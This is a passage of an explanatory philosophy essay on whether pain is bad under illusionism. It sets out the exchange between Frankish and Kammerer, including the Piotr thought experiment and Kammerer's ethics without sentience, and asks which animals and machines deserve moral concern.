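Frankish thinks the critics confuse a theory of pain with pain itself. Hippocrates proposed that epilepsy was not a divine affliction, but he did not deny that people had seizures. Everyone can agree on examples of pain, such as the state Frankish would be in if someone punched him on the nose, and still disagree about its nature. He thinks they can also agree that these states are bad before anyone has explained why.

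Frankish's own explanation is that pain is bad because of how it affects people. Someone in severe pain has a strong sense that part of their body is being harmed. This sense takes over their attention, disrupts their thinking and creates an overwhelming desire for relief, and they become anxious, restless and helpless. Frankish thinks the badness of pain consists in these reactions, all of which illusionists accept as real. On this view pain is still bad in itself, because a state made up of reactions can be bad in itself.

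A critic may ask why a state that grips someone and makes them want to escape is bad, and not just powerful. Frankish says little in reply, but so does a realist who answers "because it hurts". Both explanations end with something most people find bad without further argument.

### Two people who want it to stop

Kammerer's test case is a man called Piotr, who has a rare disease. Every night he wakes and spends an hour in the most excruciating pain imaginable, unable to move or speak. By morning the episode has left no trace in his mind. His zombie twin spends the hour in exactly the same physical and functional state. The twin also judges that everything is awful and desperately wants it to stop, but he has no felt qualities.

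Kammerer adds a third man, Andrei, who is physically and functionally just like Piotr during the hour but feels pure bliss. What people should say about the three men depends on what they think makes suffering bad.

| What makes suffering bad | Piotr | Zombie twin | Andrei |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the feel | Very bad | Not bad | Good |
| Only the reactions and blocked desires | Very bad | Equally bad | Equally bad |
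| Both | Very bad | Less bad | Less bad, or mixed |

Kammerer finds the twin's hour bad, but less bad than Piotr's, and finds it unacceptable to say that Andrei's is as bad as Piotr's. He suspects that people who say pain is bad because we dislike it are imagining a felt dislike without saying so, since otherwise they would judge all three cases alike.

Frankish replies by examining how people imagine Piotr. He recalls the worst pain he has ever had, supposes that Piotr's is at least as bad, and adds the thought that no functional description could capture it. But if illusionism is true, the pain he recalls was a functional state, and the twin is in that state too. The twin's hour seems less bad only because people imagine it in so little detail, as a few items labelled "desire" and "judgement". If they could imagine every detail, they would be imagining the kind of pain they remember.

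This shows that an illusionist can consistently say the two men are equally badly off. It won't persuade a realist, who thinks the remembered pain had a feel that the twin lacks. Frankish's other reply is a stronger challenge to anyone who thinks only the feel matters. To judge how bad the feel is by itself, we would have to strip away Piotr's reactions, as with the properties of the toothache, until he did not even believe he was in pain. He would then have the same state of mind as someone in no pain, yet be in agony. Frankish can't imagine this, and doesn't find it worse than having all the reactions without the feel.

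Andrei is just as hard to imagine. If the disease left him able to speak, he would beg for painkillers, and most people would give them to him without wondering whether he was enjoying himself. People with pain asymbolia, whose pains don't distress them, also suggest that aversion matters a great deal. But none of this proves that the feel adds nothing, because a physicalist realist can accept that aversion matters and say that the cases require us to separate the feel from the aversion when the two are really one.

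### Kammerer's ethics without sentience

In *Ethics without sentience*, Kammerer does more than defend illusionism against the moral objection. He thinks that all physicalists, including those who believe that felt qualities exist, should stop basing ethics on sentience, by which he means the capacity for phenomenally conscious states. Many philosophers and scientists think that only sentient creatures matter in a special way. Kammerer compares the role of sentience in their ethics to the role that the will of God has played for believers, who agreed that they must obey it but disagreed about what it was.

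One of Kammerer's two arguments concerns justification. People are usually surer that pain is bad than they are of other moral claims, because attending to a pain seems enough to show that it is bad. But physicalists of every kind have to say that introspection misrepresents pain, since pain doesn't seem to be a physical process. Kammerer concludes that introspection deserves no special trust about whether pain is bad. That belief could be mistaken, like the belief of many Greeks that slavery was not wrong in itself, which people now reject.

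In *Preserving the Normative Significance of Sentience*, Dung replies that physicalism gives no reason to expect introspection to be wrong about whether pain is bad. A sailor who thinks angry gods send storms may still be right that storms are dangerous. But nobody can check whether pain is bad in the way that sailors can confirm the danger of storms by counting wrecks. Kammerer thinks defenders of introspection now have to show that it is reliable on this point, and maintains in a 2024 reply that the threat to sentience-based ethics remains.

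Kammerer suggests that ethics could rest on desires, among other possibilities, instead of sentience. On this proposal, an animal's pain is bad because it continues when the animal wants it to stop. Researchers can define a desire by what it does, so they don't need introspection to find out which animals have them. Kammerer doesn't want desire to become a new dividing line between creatures that matter and those that don't. Some theorists think even bacteria value some conditions over others, while humans can care about something and also want to go on caring about it. He thinks such differences should affect how much a desire counts.

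This proposal implies that Piotr, the twin and Andrei are equally badly off, a verdict Kammerer found unacceptable in Andrei's case. His suspicion about felt dislike also applies to blocked desires. If they seem bad only because people picture them as felt, the proposal needs some other support. He accepts part of this, and warns that people can't drop sentience and keep all their old reasons for caring about animals.

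Kammerer's proposal also makes it harder to explain why surgeons use anaesthetics. People care about the pain a patient would feel but hardly at all about any unconscious pain processing during the operation. If some of that processing involves something like a blocked desire, Kammerer has to explain why it matters so much less than felt pain. Frankish can say that an anaesthetised patient has few of the reactions that make pain bad.

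### Suffering that never causes a cry

Epiphenomenalists avoid the moral objection because they think suffering is real and feels as bad as anyone supposes. But on their view, suffering never causes a cry for help. When someone trapped in a car screams and a passer-by comes, the agony caused neither the scream nor the rescue. The rescuers can still relieve the agony, because a painkiller changes the brain state that produces it.

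Epiphenomenalists can therefore treat people just as everyone else does. But their view has the odd implication that the awfulness of suffering has never moved anyone to act, and that people who campaigned against torture would have made the same speeches even if no victim had felt anything.

Epiphenomenalists also have to take Andrei's case more seriously than other people do. On their view, different laws of nature, like those Cutter and Crummett imagine, might have paired Piotr's brain state with bliss. If only the feel matters, then under those laws it would be kind to ignore people's pleas for relief. Epiphenomenalists trust that the actual laws are not like this. Physicalist realists don't face this problem, because they identify the pain with the brain state.

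### Which animals and machines deserve concern

People who think that felt qualities are what matter, and that these qualities go beyond anything physical, have to find out whether each creature has them. Studying a lobster's nerves, for example, can at best supply clues. Frankish notes that some theories limit these qualities to humans while others extend them as far as every elementary particle, and that no experiment can decide between them. He thinks it would be strange if something so important to ethics were so hard to detect. Moral instincts would not help, because evolution could have tuned them only to physical signs of feeling.

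This objection is strongest against dualists and panpsychists. Physicalist realists can look for the physical state that pain consists of, but Kammerer argues that they face a different difficulty. Suppose that in humans consciousness is global broadcasting, in which the brain makes a piece of information available to many of its systems at once. Dung, setting out Kammerer's argument, points out that rabbits have something similar but not identical. There may be no answer to whether it is similar enough to count as consciousness, even for someone who knows everything about rabbits. The same difficulty arises for birds, whose brains have no cortex, and for machines that broadcast information without a brain.

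In such cases, Kammerer says, people can only decide how to use the word. Yet it seems wrong for a choice of words to settle whether it is permissible to hurt a rabbit, so he concludes that sentience can't be what gives a creature its moral standing. Dung accepts some indeterminacy but thinks there is too little of it to rule out sentience as the basis of moral standing.

Illusionists expect borderline cases of this kind, just as biologists do when they ask whether viruses are alive. Frankish wants researchers to record how a creature responds to a standard range of stimuli and place it in what he calls "consciousness space", according to how its responses compare with those of other creatures. For example, they could test whether a lobster guards a wound, gives up food to avoid a shock, or stays agitated after the shock has ended. People would then ask how, rather than whether, they should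 care about the lobster. Frankish admits that such research can't settle how much weight the lobster's suffering should have against human interests. People still have to choose that weight, though they can give better and worse reasons for their choice.

Frankish also holds that a creature can matter without having the illusion of felt qualities. The illusion is a further set of reactions that may add worry or comfort to a pain, but the pain is bad without it. A dog that could never form the idea of a felt quality therefore deserves concern. Likewise, a machine would not earn concern merely by producing claims to have an inner life, and people would have to examine what its other states do.

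Integrated information theory offers realists a definite answer about whether machines are conscious, because it assigns every physical system a degree of consciousness. But Kammerer notes that it ranks some very simple networks above human beings, which makes it a poor guide to what deserves moral concern.

Some people who believe in felt qualities already set aside the question of whether a creature has them when they have to make decisions. Kammerer reports that Marian Dawkins, who studies animal welfare, advises relying on evidence about what animals want until the science of consciousness has made more progress. Levy, discussing insects, crustaceans and their relatives, recommends dropping the assumption that a creature must be phenomenally conscious to have moral standing, because its other mental states are less open to doubt. Kammerer agrees with Dawkins about what to study, but he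 thinks we should rely on that evidence permanently.
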